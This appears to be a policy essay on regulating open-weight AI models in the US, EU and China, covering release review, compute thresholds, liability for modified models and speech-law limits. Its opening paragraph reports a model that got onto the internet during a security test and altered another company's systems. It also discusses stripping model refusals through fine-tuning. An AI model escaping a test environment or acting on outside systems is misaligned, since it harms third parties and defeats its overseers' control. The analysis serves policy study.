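Exempting open-weight models from review is hard to defend on safety grounds. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test because of a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, which would exempt it from review under the reported policy, even though Meta could no longer correct it after release.

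Reviewers can examine an open-weight model with its refusals already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This is the better answer to the common objection that review is pointless because people can strip out the model's safeguards. MacCarthy instead answers that people can also get around the safeguards on closed models, which is true but a little weak, since a closed provider can notice and respond.

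### State laws and the bills in Congress

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. California's law also covers open weights, because it defines deploying a model as making it available to others to use, modify or copy. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require a licence to publish weights.

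Three larger proposals are before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
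- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

A power to block an open-weight model is useful only if the regulator can use it before the weights are published. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement meets this condition if "release" includes putting weights online and approval for a hosted service does not automatically cover the weights. DeepSeek's policy treats hosting a model and releasing its weights as separate decisions, and a law could do the same.

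Liability under the SAFE AI Act would be harder to apply. If someone downloads a model, retrains it and gives it new software, and the model then attacks a hospital, a court would have to decide whether the developer had any part in the "unintended action". Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months. By then, open-weight models would probably be better at hacking than today's best closed models, unless the lag between open and closed models grows a lot.

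### The European Union's open-source exemptions

The EU's AI Act treats large language models as "general-purpose AI models". Most developers of these models, whom the Act calls providers, must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and information about its architecture and use, is exempt from the first two duties but must still meet the other two.

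Publishing a model's weights isn't enough to qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that limit commercial use or set special terms for users above a certain size. GLM-5.2's MIT licence should qualify, but K3's probably doesn't, because large hosting companies need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

The exemption also disappears if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, and the Commission can add other models with similar capabilities. A common approximation for the total is

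operations = 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the training-compute threshold after training on roughly 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so K3 is very likely over the threshold.

Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this and covers the same four areas of risk as DeepSeek's policy. By early 2026 neither DeepSeek nor Meta had signed the code, but the Act still applies to them if they offer a model in the EU. Uploading weights to a public site counts as offering the model.

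Some of these duties don't suit open weights well. A provider can hardly track incidents on other people's machines, and protecting weights from theft makes little sense after it has published them.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model. A hosted model would then be switched off in Europe, but for an open-weight model the order would remove only the provider's own download page, and existing copies would remain available. The EU has the strictest binding rules on testing, but for open-weight models their effect depends on companies complying before publication.

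### Who answers for a modified model

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. A small firm that adapts a model to its own contracts therefore does not have to document the whole model.

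It also lets people who remove safeguards stay well below the limit. Suppose someone fine-tuned K3 on 305 million tokens, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attacks on filtered models. That would take about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations by the formula above. If K3's original training took 10²⁵ operations, the limit is 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than 17,000 times as much. The person who made K3 more dangerous would have none of a provider's duties under the AI Act, although other laws could still apply.

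The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and lets people claim compensation for injury or damage from a defective product without proving negligence. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others takes on the manufacturer's liability, regardless of how much computation the modification used. A company that removed a model's refusals and sold the result could therefore be liable as its manufacturer.

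Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies only to products that reach the market after that date. K3 and GLM-5.3 both came out earlier. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a modified model for free is probably exempt, but it is less clear whether the exclusion covers a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service.

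The United States has no federal statute on AI developers' liability. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe the law as emerging through lawsuits and state rules. A victim would have to identify the model before suing, and investigators often cannot do that.

### China's support for openness and control

The Chinese government encourages open release. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for openness and open source, but also for security, controllability and better protection against loss of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks some foreign observers misread the speech as a commitment to keep publishing weights whatever the risk. In his view, Beijing wants both openness and security and has yet to decide how to balance them.

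China also has more experience than the United States in checking models in advance. Companies must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before offering a generative AI service to the public, and Graylin and Rosenwasser count more than 700 large models that had done so by the end of 2025. But these rules apply to services for people in mainland China and don't clearly cover a developer that only posts weights on a foreign website, though DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI all run public services too.

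Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal means or otherwise. It allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so officials presumably found the risk acceptable. Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change this. He does not expect fear of dissidents to do so, because the state watches the Chinese internet closely. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego told Shen (2026) that China might come to judge such models too dangerous to release, "especially in open form".

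In October 2026 the government proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. AsiaOne reports that the draft cites the risk to critical infrastructure and government systems, and that it was still open for public comment late that month.

It is unclear whether the controls would cover published weights. AsiaOne's account mentions technologies and tools, but not weights or open release. A general model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro can help with hacking, as a programming course can, but a ban broad enough to cover every capable coding model would end the open releases that Xi encourages. GLM-5.3 is a more likely target because Z.AI trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities. China's existing rules on technology exports also mostly concern transfers through trade, investment or cooperation,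 and a free download doesn't clearly count as any of these.

Chinese officials could settle whether the rules cover weights by adding a sentence about them. China set a partial precedent in 2020 when it added personalised recommendation technology to its export control list, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. If the final rules cover weights, they would matter more than any US rule, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

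### Download sites and server companies

MacCarthy argues that a government can enforce a ban on a dangerous model even after its weights are published, because people usually download weights from a site like Hugging Face and often run them on servers from companies like Amazon. American law applies to both. The model would remain available on file-sharing networks, but most businesses would stop using it.

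A ban would have some effect, but mostly on the wrong people. A law-abiding hospital would stop using the model at once, while a criminal would look for another copy. Compulsory removal is still worthwhile for models with few legitimate uses, such as one trained to help with weapons.

Download sites currently have few duties of this kind. In the US, Section 230 shields websites from most civil claims over what users post, but not from federal criminal law. How it applies to model weights is unsettled. In the EU, the Digital Services Act protects a hosting site from liability for illegal content only if the site does not know about the content or acts quickly once it does. A regulator could notify Hugging Face that a model was illegal only if a law already made it illegal.

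In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report some who trained large models. The reporting requirement would not have applied to customers who only ran a finished model, such as K3 on eight rented B300s. A rule aimed at misuse would have to cover running very large models as well. It should probably require only that providers check identities and respond to complaints, because inspecting what customers do on rented machines would destroy the confidentiality that makes self-hosting attractive.

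### Should the law be able to stop a release?

The best reason to regulate release is that publication is the last moment when one decision controls every copy. If a government wrongly allows a dangerous model, it has to rely on download sites, server companies and police in every country to contain it. RAND's review of developers' testing also showed that they have not made up for the lack of such rules themselves.

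In the United States, such rules can be challenged under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before there was a final ruling.

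Commentators disagree about whether weights are like Bernstein's code. One Lawfare essay argues that they are not, because programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights only instruct a machine. A second Lawfare essay argues that language models are models of expression and deserve the strictest protection. The first view seems more persuasive for the file itself, since nobody can read it, but a court might also consider that banning publication stops researchers from studying the model.

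*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing regime without waiting for courts to decide. In other licensing cases, courts have looked for clear criteria, a deadline for the decision and quick judicial review. The June 2026 order to Anthropic would have done badly by that standard because the letter gave no details of the government's concern. A law that required tests and let officials block only models that failed them would have a better chance of meeting the standard.

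The possible loss of users to Chinese models is a harder problem. Another Just Security essay adds that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow Chinese progress. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the day after the order to Anthropic and advertised it as free of borders. Z.AI must have started building the model before the order, but the order gave foreign companies a good reason to want weights of their own.

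How much displacement matters depends on the rule. In late 2026, a ban on American open weights would not be worth the displacement it caused, since gpt-oss and Inkling are far from the most dangerous models anyone can download. A testing requirement would cause much less displacement, because few customers would change suppliers over some weeks of testing before publication.

The requirement would also have to apply to Chinese models to do much good. MacCarthy proposes making compliance with US safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States, and using this as leverage in talks with China. Moonshot, which wants income from large hosting companies, would have more to lose than a developer that gives its weights away under an MIT licence and sells little in America.

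A modest version would require developers to wait between launching a hosted model and publishing its weights. With a sixty-day wait for K3.1 Pro, the UK AI Security Institute's results would have come out before the weights, while most customers used the hosted version. The United States and the EU could require this of their own companies, but requiring it of Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI would take a decision by the Chinese government.
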